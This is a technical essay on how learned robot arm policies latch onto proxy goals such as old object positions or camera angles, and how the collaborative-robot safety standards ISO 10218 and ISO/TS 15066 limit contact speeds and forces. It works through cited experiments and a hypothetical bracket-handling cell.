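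More demonstrations of the neglected tasks also helped, sometimes a lot. With none, the unmodified policy never put a cup in a basket. With one, it succeeded in 2 of 10 trials, and with two, it succeeded in 8. For the right-hand cup, however, zero, one and two demonstrations gave 0, 3 and 2 successes. Adding a couple of demonstrations takes little effort, but the policy still needs to be tested afterward to see whether they helped.

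### A camera angle as a proxy

A policy can wrongly rely on something that isn't on the bench. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested three policies trained on pooled demonstrations from Open X-Embodiment. When told in a simulator to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently picked up a Coke can. The pool included both tasks, but in separate datasets from different sources.

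Researchers reproduced the problem on a physical arm by fine-tuning π0 on one task filmed from viewpoint A and a different task filmed from viewpoint B. When the camera was at A and the instruction described B's task, the arm carried out A's task because the policy had learned to associate each task with its camera angle.

Their explanation uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one quantity tells you about another. Let $u$ stand for the factors that should determine the action, such as the instruction and the object's position, and $v$ for those that should not, such as the viewpoint. Suppose the training data consist of two equally large datasets that share no tasks or viewpoints, and that viewpoint and task are independent within each dataset. The viewpoint then identifies which dataset an image came from, and so which tasks are possible. That is one bit of information,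 the answer to one yes-or-no question.

Xing and colleagues compare this one bit with how varied the data are. Entropy, written $H$, measures variety in bits. Here $H(u)$ is one bit for the choice of dataset plus the average entropy of $u$ inside the two datasets, and the same goes for $v$. If $C$ is the sum of all four entropies inside the datasets, then $H(u) + H(v) = 2 + C/2$, and the normalized mutual information is

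$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)} = \frac{4}{C+4}$$

With one task and one viewpoint per dataset, $C = 0$ and the measure is 1, so the viewpoint is a perfect substitute for the task. With four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints per dataset, every entropy is 2 bits, $C = 8$ and the measure falls to 1/3.

However, extra variety inside each dataset only dilutes the correlation. The original one bit remains because the viewpoint still identifies the dataset. Overlap between the datasets can remove it, and a second result gives an upper bound on the measure that falls to zero when they overlap completely. These results describe the data, and whether a given network will exploit the correlation is an empirical question.

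Xing and colleagues trained three kinds of policy in simulation. More variety within each dataset and a smaller gap between the two datasets generally reduced the policies' reliance on viewpoint, which is broadly consistent with the formula.

By contrast, when researchers in one experiment increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint, the tested policy's success on new combinations fell to zero. A team could make the same mistake with the bracket cell by collecting demonstrations at ten different benches with the tray beside the fixture at every one. The data would look varied, but the fixture's position would still perfectly predict the tray's.

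On the physical arm, the most effective fix was to add a third object filmed from both viewpoints to link the datasets. This raised success on the new combinations from 20% to 75% and eliminated the wrong-task behavior. Where new filming is impractical, software can generate images of the existing demonstrations from the other viewpoint, which raised success to 55%.

Policies can learn spurious meanings for words in the same way. In one experiment in *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the policies learned during training to associate "red" with moving downward, which misled them when the red object was at the top.

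### When the object moves

Changing the instruction in a fixed scene is a good test of whether the arm follows instructions. It does not test the change that occurs in the bracket cell, where the tray moves and the instruction stays the same.

Pang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Is OpenVLA Truly Robust?* that OpenVLA, an early open policy, succeeded only when the object was at one of the two positions it had occupied in training. Even then the success rate never exceeded 50%, because the arm reached for one of the two positions at random. Fei and colleagues tested ten policies, including the original OpenVLA. Several coped well with extra clutter on the table, but success dropped significantly when the target moved, so a policy can evidently ignore irrelevant objects and still rely on where the target used to be.

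In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) swapped the positions of the requested object and another object, then recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of the six policies closed it almost exclusively at the requested object's old position, which now held the wrong object. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same but reached the requested object in 42 of 200 trials.

Going to the old place is consistent with two proxy goals. The policy might go wherever the arm always went in that scene, or wherever the named object always stood. To tell these apart, the researchers needed a proxy-distinguishing situation, one in which the two goals call for different actions. They kept the scene the same and asked for a different object, which was not where it had stood in training.

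When asked for a different object, OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA still went to the scene's old target. π0 and π0-FAST went to where the requested object had stood in training, as did π0.5 in most trials. A new instruction would therefore change which part of the bench is dangerous when π0 controls the robot, but would hardly change it with OpenVLA-OFT.

The same study examined how π0.5 could locate an object and still miss it. The network's attention weights set how strongly one part of its input influences the processing of another. When the researchers moved a wine bottle, attention from the word for the bottle to the bottle's new position rose from 0% to 30%. The new location was therefore available inside the network, even though the arm mostly went elsewhere.

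The instruction can influence π0.5's actions directly or by changing how the network processes the image. Zhang, Li and colleagues blocked each route in turn and counted how often the gripper closed on the moved object, using a stricter criterion than before. It did so in 29 of 200 trials with neither route blocked, 0 with the image route blocked, and 64 with the direct route blocked. The direct route was therefore moving the arm toward the object's old position.

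In the original scenes, the policy still reached the object in 199 of 200 trials with its direct route blocked. Both routes lead to the same spot when nothing has moved, so training does little to favor either one. The bracket policy has the same problem with $p$ and $f + d$, except that both seem to be active in the same network.

This also explains a weakness in Fang and colleagues' remedy, which amplifies all of the instruction's influence, including its influence through the direct route. When Zhang, Li and colleagues tested the remedy on moved objects, using the version without a second policy, successful reaches for the alphabet soup fell from 21 to 5 out of 50. Most of the time the gripper closed on the butter, which stood in the soup's old place. Success on the original tasks also fell, from 96.7% to 87.7%.

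Their own method strengthens the route through the image and suppresses the direct one. This raised success from 16.6% to 40.8% on the set of tasks where π0.5 had the most trouble reaching moved objects, but lowered it by 1.5 percentage points on the original tasks. It didn't help when the network had failed to locate the object, as with a bottle of barbecue sauce.

In a further test that left the old places empty, π0.5 did worse the farther the target had moved. It reached every target that had moved less than 20 cm, 55% of those that had moved 20 to 30 cm, and 24% of those that had moved farther. Beyond 30 cm, it completed the task only 6% of the time, and the other five policies reached at most 3% of targets and completed no tasks. The tray in the invented bracket cell moved 40 cm, which is in this last range.

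### Wrong task or lost skill

A success rate doesn't distinguish failures in which the arm skillfully did something else from those in which it fumbled. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, had people label what π0.5 did in 381 trials with altered scenes or instructions. In 69% of trials the arm followed a familiar behavior from training, usually the scene's original task and sometimes another one. It followed the new requirement at least approximately in 27%, and its motion was incoherent in 4%. Excluding conditions where the familiar behavior could still have been correct raises the 69% to 87%.

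Repeating the trials with Nvidia's GR00T-N1.7 policy gave a similar result, with 73% familiar behavior and 14% at least roughly correct behavior.

π0.5 seems to select a familiar target area and then use vision to home in on whatever is there. When Chen and colleagues moved a target by 10 cm, the arm generally adjusted and followed it. When they then swapped two objects and also shifted them slightly, the arm tracked the wrong object in all nine trials, correcting its path to reach whichever one was now near the original target's place. These adjustments rule out the simplest explanation, that the arm replays stored coordinates.

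In the bracket cell, a policy with a camera might steer toward a hand in the tray's old place instead of away from it. If the final correction homes in on whatever occupies that spot, the hand could make the delivery more accurate. This is speculation, because the experiments used groceries and a hand looks very different from a tray.

Emukpere and colleagues tried to separate skill from choice of target by measuring them separately. Their simulated arm had to grasp one of five objects, and they trained and tested policies with increasingly random placement. The results for SmolVLA were:

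| Placement of each object | Grasped the right object | Grasped any object | Ended within 5 cm of the right object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region of 4 × 6 cm | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Region of 8 × 12 cm | 37% | 48% | 93% |
| Region of 12 × 16 cm | 41% | 50% | 100% |
| Anywhere on the 35 × 50 cm workspace | 2% | 12% | 4% |

They conclude that the policies keep the ability to grasp but lose the ability to choose the right object. The results table supports this only in part. With fully random placement, the arm rarely grasped anything, and even with a single object, when it had no choice to make, it succeeded only 15% of the time. Much of the collapse in the bottom row therefore looks like lost skill. Increasing the data from 10,000 to 100,000 demonstrations made no real difference to SmolVLA, while π0.5 improved slightly, from 4% to 6%.

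A cleaner test used five small regions. Each object appeared in three of them during training and in the other two during testing, so the policy had seen every object and every region, but not the tested pairs. Success fell from 44% to 0%, and the arm ended near the right object in 2% of trials instead of 100%. The policy still grasped something in 31% of trials, compared with 57% for familiar pairs, so it had lost only part of its grasping skill.

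Policies can also fail in the opposite way, by choosing the right target but aiming poorly. In tests on a physical two-armed robot, Zhang, Qi and Zheng (2025), in *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, found that two policies with success rates below 15% moved the gripper to roughly the right location about 80% of the time but then missed the grasp, in one task by less than a centimeter. The study also recorded a wrong-task failure, in which the command to put a sponge in a pot triggered the dish-cleaning routine.

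Emukpere and colleagues observed that in most failures the arm made smooth, confident grasping motions toward seemingly arbitrary places. An engineer might reasonably call this lost skill rather than a wrong goal, but it would give a coworker just as little warning.

### Is narrow fine-tuning to blame?

One could object that these experiments mostly show the effects of fine-tuning a policy on a few nearly identical scenes. On this view, better data would solve the problem, which should fade as robotics matures.

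Zhang, Qi and Zheng fine-tuned π0 on 100 or 200 demonstrations per task, with the objects in varied positions. Its average success over four tasks was 72.3% in familiar arrangements and 66.8% when the objects moved, a far smaller drop than in the LIBERO tests. When the objects were also unfamiliar, it averaged 58.5%. Varied demonstrations do not fully explain these results, because the success rate of ACT, a smaller policy trained from scratch for each task, fell from 48.3% to 17.8% when the objects moved. π0's earlier training on other robots' data probably helped.

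Chen and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison on a physical UR5e, a collaborative arm made by Universal Robots. They trained each policy on 400 demonstrations. The policy succeeded in 3 of 40 trials at new positions when all the demonstrations came from one layout, and in 30 of 40 when they were spread over four. Pairing demonstrations that shared an instruction but required different movements, and training on both in the same step, raised this to 35 of 40. Success in the familiar layouts fell only from 40 to 37 out of 40. Spreading demonstrations over several layouts seems clearly worth the effort for a team that is already planning to collect data.

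However, the training data has to vary in the right ways. In simulation, Chen and colleagues created extra demonstrations by mirroring the scenes, which changed where things had to go. When tested with new destinations, the retrained policy wrongly carried out the original placement in 3 of 30 trials, down from 29. But every instruction in those training tasks still involved a bowl, and the policy picked up the bowl even when the instruction named a different object. Mirroring some scenes front to back changed the required action but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image, and success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%. The policy had to choose between two movements, and the image contained too little information to determine which was right.

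Retraining on more varied data gave similarly uneven results. Fei and colleagues retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with shifted cameras, but only from 68.7% to 77.6% with altered layouts.

Training before fine-tuning also contributes to the problem. The three policies that fetched the can had trained on one of the largest collections of training data available. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that before any fine-tuning on LIBERO, π0's attention failed to follow moved objects, while π0.5's did follow them.

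Narrow fine-tuning is likely in a factory, which has one bench, one product and a strong incentive to collect demonstrations quickly. The bracket cell's training data were too narrow, but recognizing this helps only if someone does so before the tray moves.

Newer policies do better on some of these tests but still fail in the same way. The trials of GR00T-N1.7 date from September 2026 and the comparison of six policies from November 2026. All the policies tested have publicly available weights, so the results may not apply to closed systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics. Most of the results come from simulation. The physical experiments are much smaller, often with 10 to 50 trials per condition, but they show both the wrong-task behavior and the benefit of varied data.

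### New coworkers

These robot experiments changed objects, instructions, cameras and starting positions. None included a coworker at the bench, so none tested a change of coworker.

A coworker is partly another feature of the layout. The bracket policy, for example, never had to learn what to do when the worker's hands weren't held back. But unlike a tray, a coworker also responds to the robot, and a policy can come to depend on those responses.

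The best-known research on unfamiliar partners uses Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soups in a small kitchen without getting in each other's way. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained agents by pairing them with copies of themselves. The agents scored well with their copies but much worse with people, because they had learned to rely on conventions that a human player had no reason to follow. Agents that instead trained with a model of human play, learned from recorded games, worked better with people.

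This is fairly similar to the tray case. The objectives "cooperate with whoever is here" and "cooperate with someone who moves exactly as I do" call for the same actions when the partner is a copy of the robot, so only a different partner can distinguish them.

Later work also varied the kitchen. *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge*, by Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), tests agents with both new partners and new kitchens. Methods that adaptively select training layouts, relatives of the regret-based training described earlier, performed poorly on it. By contrast, *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, by Jha and colleagues (2025), reports that agents trained with copies of themselves across a very large number of different kitchens cooperated better with new partners, including people. A convention that depends on one kitchen's shape is of little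 use in another, so the agents had to learn something more general. If this carries over to robots, moving the tray during training might also make a policy safer with a new coworker.

That is very uncertain. Overcooked is a grid game whose cooks can block each other but can't injure anyone. When they cooperate badly, both players often get stuck, which is closer to losing skill than to competently doing the wrong thing.

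A more dangerous failure could happen during a handover. Suppose everyone in the demonstrations stopped moving their hand once they had a firm grip on the bracket. A policy could learn to let go when the hand stops. If a new coworker then paused just short of the bracket, perhaps to look for a safe place to hold it, the robot would drop 2 kg of sharp metal on their foot.

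## What the collaborative robot standards measure and limit

The standards for collaborative applications protect workers mainly by limiting how hard a robot arm can hit someone and how close it can come while moving. The same limits apply whether a learned policy or a written program controls the arm. But the engineer who sets them must assume where the arm and the worker might make contact, and a policy with the wrong goal can make that assumption false.

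### The 2025 standards

ISO 10218, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 is for manufacturers and covers the robot as they sell it. Part 2 covers the finished application and is mainly for integrators, the companies that combine a robot with a gripper, workpieces and safeguards for a particular job. The standard covers a fixed arm at a factory bench, but if the arm is mounted on a mobile platform, the standard excludes hazards from the platform's movement.

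*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) explains that the 2011 editions did not cover people and robots working in the same space. ISO filled this gap in 2016 with ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification, which is more provisional than a standard. It set limits on force, pressure and speed. The 2025 edition incorporated most of its requirements, mainly in Part 2.

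Part 2 therefore grew from 72 to 223 pages, according to *ANSI and A3 Publish Revised R15.06 Industrial Robot Safety Standard* (van der Hoeven, 2025). The United States adopted both parts as R15.06-2025. According to BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), European countries have adopted the ISO text of Part 2 unchanged and must withdraw conflicting national standards by March 2027.

Part 1 now divides robots into two classes. Class I is for arms too weak to pose a significant hazard. *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, an ELE Times article by a member of the standards committee, gives the thresholds as under 10 kg, 250 mm/s and 50 N. Safety functions on Class I arms can meet a lower reliability grade. All other robots are in Class II, including the arm in the bracket cell, which has 20 kg of moving mass.

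The revised Part 1 also requires more than 20 safety functions, up from only a few in the 2011 edition, according to Machine Design. These functions include emergency stops, monitored speed limits and monitored limits on where the arm can go.

Under both parts, safety still depends on the whole application, not the arm alone. Roberta Nelson Shea, who led the committee, explained why by asking whether an application is acceptable if the robot is weak but handling a knife (quoted in Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*). The same question applies to the bracket cell, where the robot handles a sharp piece of metal.

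### How fast an arm may hit a hand

Power and force limiting permits contact as long as force and pressure stay below the limits set for the body part involved. ISO/TS 15066 includes a simple formula that converts a force limit into a speed limit.

The formula treats the hand as a spring. Squeezing a spring of stiffness $k$ until it pushes back with force $F$ stores an energy of $F^2/2k$. A collision at relative speed $v$ can supply at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\mu v^2$, where $\mu$ is the reduced mass, a combination of the masses of the hand and the robot. As *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) explains, the specification assumes the worst case, in which all of this energy goes into the body. Setting the two energies equal gives

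$$v = \frac{F}{\sqrt{\mu k}}, \qquad \frac{1}{\mu} = \frac{1}{m_H} + \frac{1}{m_R}, \qquad m_R = \frac{M}{2} + m_L$$

Here $m_H$ is the mass of the hand and $m_R$ is the effective mass of the robot, $M/2 + m_L$, where $M$ is the mass of the robot's moving parts and $m_L$ is the payload. Halving $M$ is an approximation, since the parts near the base hardly move when the gripper does. The final draft of the new Part 2 kept this approximation, according to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024).

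A robot may apply up to 140 N of sustained force to a person's hand, or 280 N in a brief contact. The specification gives the hand a stiffness of 75 N/mm and a mass of 0.6 kg. The table of limits also appears in *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), published by the German accident insurance association DGUV.

The bracket arm has 20 kg of moving mass, including the gripper, and carries 2 kg. Its effective mass is therefore $10 + 2 = 12$ kg, and the reduced mass is

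$$\mu = \left(\frac{1}{0.6} + \frac{1}{12}\right)^{-1} \approx 0.57 \text{ kg}$$

With $F = 280$ N and $k = 75{,}000$ N/m, the speed limit is about 1.35 m/s. The arm's moving mass hardly affects this limit, because a free hand is so light that the arm knocks it away. Doubling that mass to 40 kg would lower the limit by only about 1%.

The 2025 revision did not change the limit values or stiffnesses, according to *ISO/TS 15066 Body Region Force and Pressure Limits*, a page from Inmotion, which supplies force-measuring equipment. The limits are guidance because ISO prints them in an informative annex. The annex on separation distance is normative, so anyone claiming to meet the standard has to follow it. Work on a successor to ISO/TS 15066, covering "biomechanical thresholds and data", began in June 2025 and is continuing, according to DIN's *Collaborative Safety*.

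DGUV explains that the force limits came from a review of 180 publications and are meant to prevent even minor injuries. The pressure limits came from tests that recorded the pressure at which each of 100 people began to feel pain. The limit is the third quartile of those readings, so about three quarters of the people began to feel pain at or below it. A contact right at the limit would therefore probably hurt most people slightly.

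### A trapped hand and a sharp edge

The 1.35 m/s figure applies to a blunt object striking a hand that is free to move. In the accident described earlier, the arm lowers a sharp bracket onto a hand resting on a bench, which changes the calculation in two ways.

First, the hand can't recoil. The standards call this quasi-static contact; in transient contact, the body part can move away. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2020) analyzes almost this case, a robot descending toward a table with a hand on it. It treats the mass of the trapped hand as infinite, so the reduced mass $\mu$ equals the robot's full effective mass, and it uses the sustained force limit of 140 N. The resulting speed limits are 0.13 m/s for a UR10e, an arm with about 30 kg of moving mass, and 0.16 m/s for a lighter KUKA arm.

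The same method gives 0.15 m/s for the bracket arm, about a ninth of the speed for a free hand. The lower force limit accounts for a factor of two, and the hand's inability to move accounts for the remaining factor of about 4.6. When the hand cannot move, the speed also depends heavily on the arm's weight.

A robot's motors can keep pressing on a trapped hand after the impact, so limiting the speed is not enough. DGUV therefore requires engineers to check the lasting force against the sustained limit and any initial peak against the higher limit. A trapped person must also have a way to get free, such as a switch that releases the brakes.

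Second, the bracket has a sharp edge. The sustained pressure limit for the back of the non-dominant hand is 190 N/cm², which a force of 140 N reaches on an area of about 0.74 cm². On any smaller area, the pressure limit is stricter than the force limit. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) accounts for this by replacing $F$ in the formula with pressure times area.

If the edge touches the hand along a strip 10 mm long and 1 mm wide, an area of 0.1 cm², the permitted force is only 19 N for a trapped hand, or 38 N for a free one.

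| Contact with the bracket arm | Permitted force | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt object, free hand | 280 N | 1.35 m/s |
| Sharp edge, free hand | 38 N | 0.18 m/s |
| Blunt object, trapped hand | 140 N | 0.15 m/s |
| Sharp edge, trapped hand | 19 N | 0.02 m/s |

Across the four rows, the same arm's permitted speed falls from a brisk walking pace to 2 cm per second, depending on what it holds and where it contacts the hand. Few factories would run a robot at the lowest speed, so an integrator would probably change the bracket or the gripper, for example by enclosing the sharp edge. DGUV similarly recommends modifying the design with larger surfaces or padding if the pressure is still too high after reducing force and speed. Large, angular and heavy workpieces are poor candidates for this type of collaboration.

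### Measured forces

The formula is crude. Svarny and colleagues found that its estimate of the robot's mass can err in both directions, although *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) describes the estimate as conservative, which would make it err on the safe side.

Two collaborative arms each struck a measuring device more than 400 times, moving downward at 0.20 to 0.40 m/s. At the same speed, the impact force varied by more than 100% depending on where the arm struck, and was generally greatest at low heights close to the robot's base. The formula gives a single value for the whole workspace, so it overestimated the force in some places and significantly underestimated it in others. The UR10e never kept the device clamped after an impact, so its lasting force was lower than the clamping calculation assumes.

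Protective equipment can also raise the safe speed. In one test, an arm with a pressure-sensitive skin wired to the emergency stop could safely move at 0.45 m/s, while the formula prescribed 0.13 m/s, according to *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022).

DGUV tells integrators to measure force and pressure on the actual application, unless they already have reliable data for it. The measuring device has a spring with the stiffness of the relevant body part. If integrators have planned the application and the arm's paths well, they can test a few contact scenarios chosen in the risk assessment instead of the whole workspace.

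Measuring force at selected test points is sensible for a programmed arm, because the integrator knows its paths. With a learned policy, the integrator must predict where the arm will go to choose those points. The force at an untested point could be much higher than at the tested ones.

### Keeping a distance

Speed and separation monitoring aims to prevent contact altogether. A scanner or camera tracks the worker, and the robot must slow or stop before the gap falls below the protective separation distance. This distance adds up everything that could close the gap before the arm is at rest:

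$$S_p = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z$$

Suppose the arm is moving toward the worker at $v_r = 1.0$ m/s. The sensor and controller take $T_r = 0.1$ s to react, and the arm then needs $T_s = 0.3$ s to brake to a stop at a constant rate. These values and those of $C$ and $Z$ below are assumptions for the example.

| Term | What it covers | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $v_h(T_r + T_s)$ | How far the worker moves before the arm has stopped | 0.64 m |
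| $v_r T_r$ | How far the arm moves before it starts braking | 0.10 m |
| $B$ | Braking distance | 0.15 m |
| $C$ | How far a hand can reach in before the sensor detects it | 0.10 m |
| $Z$ | Errors in the measured positions of worker and arm | 0.10 m |
| $S_p$ | Protective separation distance | 1.09 m |

*Orienting safety assurance with outcomes of hazard analysis and risk assessment* (Chemweno, Pintelon and Decre, 2020) gives the worker's speed $v_h$ as 1.6 m/s, the value that ISO/TS 15066 uses for someone approaching the robot. This speed makes the largest contribution by far. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) criticizes the standard method as over-reactive, partly because it assumes that the person moves at a constant velocity.

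Rearranging the equation gives the highest speed the arm may have at a measured distance $S$. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) uses this form. With $a$ for the arm's deceleration (here 3.3 m/s²) and $C$ and $Z$ combined into $D$,

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{v_h^2 + (aT_r)^2 + 2a(S - D)} - aT_r - v_h$$

At 0.36 m the permitted speed is zero. If the bracket cell's tray has moved 40 cm and the worker's hand is where the tray used to be, even a policy that correctly follows the tray could approach it at only about 7 cm per second. A cell where people and robots share a bench would therefore spend much of its time stopped or moving very slowly. A common solution is to monitor distance while people are farther away and switch to contact limits when they come close. The safety of close work then depends on the speeds in the earlier table.

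### Performance levels

A speed limit protects people only if the circuit that enforces it works, so the standards grade the reliability of each safety function by performance level, from a (the least reliable) to e. Level d, the most common requirement for robots, allows between one dangerous failure in a million hours (about 114 years of continuous operation) and one in ten million. A dangerous failure stops the function from working when it is needed. For example, a speed monitor might no longer detect excessive speed.

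The 2011 standards required level d for almost every safety function, and a design in which no single fault could disable the function. This usually meant two redundant channels. The 2025 edition assigns each function a default level. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* lists level c for the emergency stop and level d for the protective stop, which safeguards trigger automatically. Level d also applies to the reduced-speed function, which keeps the robot at or below 250 mm/s. Designers can use a different level if they carry out a more thorough risk assessment.

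Redundancy is no longer mandatory if the function's rate of dangerous failures is below $4.43 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour, or about one every 258 years. The committee member writing for ELE Times says the number came out of years of debate. One of his objections to the old rule was that random hardware failures are a smaller concern in complex technology than systematic failures, which come from faults in the design.

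The bracket policy has this kind of systematic fault. It never delivers to the wrong place while the tray is beside the fixture, but does so every time once the tray has moved. A failure rate per hour averages over these two situations and describes neither well.

A learned policy does not normally need a performance level, provided that no safety function relies on it. If a designer relied on the policy's learned behavior of slowing down near hands, that behavior would be a safety function. To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that it fails dangerously less than once in a million hours, the designer would need about three million hours without a dangerous failure. The tests would also have to cover the layouts and coworkers that the policy will encounter in use.

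When engineers measure contact forces, DGUV does not let them count any restriction on speed or force that is not an identified safety function. The integrator has to switch the restriction off for the measurement or assume the worst case. A policy's usual gentleness therefore doesn't count, which seems right given how little is known about when it would stop.

### Where the policy's goal enters

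None of the formulas has a term for the robot's objective. The objective affects the assessment only through what the integrator declares about the task and layout and what misuse the integrator considers foreseeable.

ISO limits Part 2 to hazards that arise when people use the application as intended or misuse it in specified, reasonably foreseeable ways. In the bracket cell, the intended use would be placing brackets in the tray. This describes where the arm should go, but the integrator would naturally read it as describing where the arm actually goes.

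The typical situations that DGUV tells integrators to foresee have the same limitation. They include people reaching into the work area, leaning over to watch, dealing with a malfunction and picking up fallen parts, as well as the arm or workpiece bumping into someone. An analyst using this list would readily imagine a hand under the bracket at the tray, but would have little reason to imagine the arm lowering a bracket onto a bare part of the bench.

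This can lead to the wrong speed limit. Suppose the integrator reassesses the cell after the tray has moved and believes that the policy follows the tray. The integrator now expects the arm only to pass the tray's old place, and might treat contact with a hand there as a glancing blow to a free hand, for which the table allows 0.18 m/s with the sharp edge. But the arm actually comes down there and traps the hand against the bench, for which the limit is 0.02 m/s. The same formula gives both limits, so the ninefold error comes entirely from the integrator's mistaken belief about the policy's goal.

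A cautious integrator could avoid this by assuming that the arm might trap a hand anywhere it can reach. Limits set this way may or may not make the policy's goal irrelevant.

Neither part of the 2025 standards has a clause or annex devoted to machine learning, and ISO does not list it among the main changes in either one. Both parts do have new requirements for cybersecurity. A learned policy therefore falls under the general provisions for the task program, risk assessment and validation.

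### When the tray, the worker or the policy changes

An assessment is valid only for the application that the integrator assessed. DGUV recommends inspecting a collaborative system every year. It lists changes that can alter the contact forces, including a modified application, different parts, a new program, worn joints or brakes, and a crash or repair. It calls for measuring force and pressure again after a retrofit or program change.

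Moving the tray changes the layout, so it should count as a modified application. Someone at the bench may not see it that way, because DGUV's example of a modification is "reconstruction", and sliding a tray 40 cm takes a few seconds. A programmed arm will miss the moved tray until a technician edits the stored position, and that edit is a program change, which also calls for new measurements. A learned policy can adapt to the tray's new position without an edit, so this second prompt to check the cell disappears.

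DGUV's list of changes does not include a new coworker. The contact limits are the same for everyone, and ISO's standards assume that operators are working adults. DGUV does ask employers to choose qualified operators, give them clear instructions and consider their health. In practice, a new coworker therefore needs training, but the robot does not need a new assessment. This is reasonable if the robot behaves the same way whoever is there. But when a policy takes camera images as input, a person with different habits changes that input and may change the robot's actions.

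Retraining the policy is most naturally treated as a program change, even if none of the code changes. The retrained network can move the arm at different speeds and along different paths, so the old force measurements may no longer apply. It may also have learned a different proxy goal. New measurements would show how hard the arm hits at the chosen test points, but they would not reveal that the arm is now heading for a different place unless someone also moved the tray during the tests.

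The safest interpretation is that all three changes call for a review of the risk assessment. DGUV's guidance already supports this fairly well for the tray and the policy, but an integrator would have to go beyond it for the coworker.

### What a review found missing

Many safeguards in ISO/TS 15066 depend on a prior risk assessment. Chemweno, Pintelon and Decre reviewed the specification clause by clause and compared it with published research on collaborative robots. They wanted to know whether designers derived their safeguards from a systematic search for hazards, as the specification intends.

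Chemweno and colleagues found many collision-avoidance algorithms, force sensors and soft coverings in the literature, but little evidence linking them to a formal hazard analysis. Researchers often treated the collision risks as known in advance. The review concluded that designers concentrate on the hazards that seem intuitive to them. It discusses neural networks as a way to steer an arm around obstacles, and therefore as a safeguard rather than a possible source of hazards.

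The specification refers designers to a standard checklist of hazards. Chemweno and colleagues consider such lists incomplete because they often leave out the design and complexity of the task, the type of manufacturing work and hazards in the surroundings. For the bracket cell, the most important of these omissions is task design. A team using a checklist will be reminded of sharp edges and crushing, but not prompted to compare the task they specified with the task the policy learned.

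One proposed process has three stages and is based on ISO 31000, a general standard for risk management. Designers would identify the sources of risk, estimate the likelihood and severity of harm, and compare the results with limits such as those for contact force. To identify hazards, they would divide the job into small steps and apply a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which combines each step with guide words that suggest ways it could deviate from what was intended.

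HAZOP looks promising for identifying the hazard of a wrong destination. Applying "other than", one of its usual guide words, to "place the bracket in the tray" prompts the analyst to ask where else the bracket might go. The analyst would still have to work out when this could happen, without any indication from the guide word that the fixture is relevant.

The method also produces an unmanageable number of scenarios when it combines many steps with many guide words, so Chemweno and colleagues suggest pruning the list, for instance by removing scenarios that experts consider infeasible. An expert who had watched the arm find the tray several thousand times could easily remove the scenario in which it lowers a bracket onto an empty part of the bench.

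## Whether independent safety limits make the policy's goal irrelevant

If an integrator sets every limit as though the arm might trap a hand anywhere within reach, proxy goals may need no special analysis at all. The full argument has four premises:

1. Safety functions run on separate hardware with a rated reliability.
2. They hold whatever the policy commands.
3. They bound every way in which the robot can hurt someone.
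4. Stopping is always safe.

If all four are true, a policy that follows the fixture spoils some parts but doesn't endanger anyone.

ISO comes close to endorsing the view that independent safety limits make the policy's goal irrelevant. Its 2021 technical report on machine learning in machinery (ISO/TR 22100-5) concludes that the ISO 12100 process can "completely" address the risks. In one example, a laser cutter learns how best to use 180 pins to push cut parts out of a metal sheet. If a part sticks, the machine tries another way, and other machines of the same type learn from the result. Guards keep people away from the cutting table, so nobody's safety depends on what the machine has learned.

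However, this conclusion covers only machines that act within boundaries the manufacturer has specified. It doesn't justify skipping hazard identification, because that is part of the ISO 12100 process. The technical report also discusses a factory vehicle that chooses its own routes among workers, but it estimates only the risk of collision.

### Separate hardware

The safety limits on a conventional robot arm are largely independent of the learned policy. The policy typically runs on an ordinary computer and sends target positions to the robot. A safety controller measures the speed and position of the joints through its own channels and stops the arm if they exceed a limit. The controller takes no input from the policy, so nothing the policy learned can change the limit.

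The premise is weaker for robots that use AI to detect people. NVIDIA has announced that Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, is building NVIDIA's processor and safety software into its system for detecting people. ISO's technical report excludes safety systems that use AI, so it provides no assurance for this kind of detector.

A defender of the argument can reasonably reply that such a detector is still separate from the policy and has a much simpler job. It detects whether somebody is there, a task that doesn't change with the layout, and engineers can test it on a great many people. But separate systems can still fail together. For example, a new coworker who crouches half hidden behind a stack of trays may be unfamiliar to both the detector and the policy.

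### Limits set for another layout

A monitored speed limit holds whatever the policy commands. But the safety controller enforces the limit that someone entered, and they may have chosen it based on where they expected the arm to go.

Suppose the integrator gave the bracket cell two speed zones, with the trapped-hand limit of 0.02 m/s near the tray and the free-hand limit of 0.18 m/s over the rest of the bench. Someone then moves the tray and correctly moves the slow zone with it. Even with the safety function working perfectly, the fixture-following arm now comes down in the fast zone and, by the usual contact formula, could press on a trapped hand with about 170 N, when the limit for that edge is 19 N.

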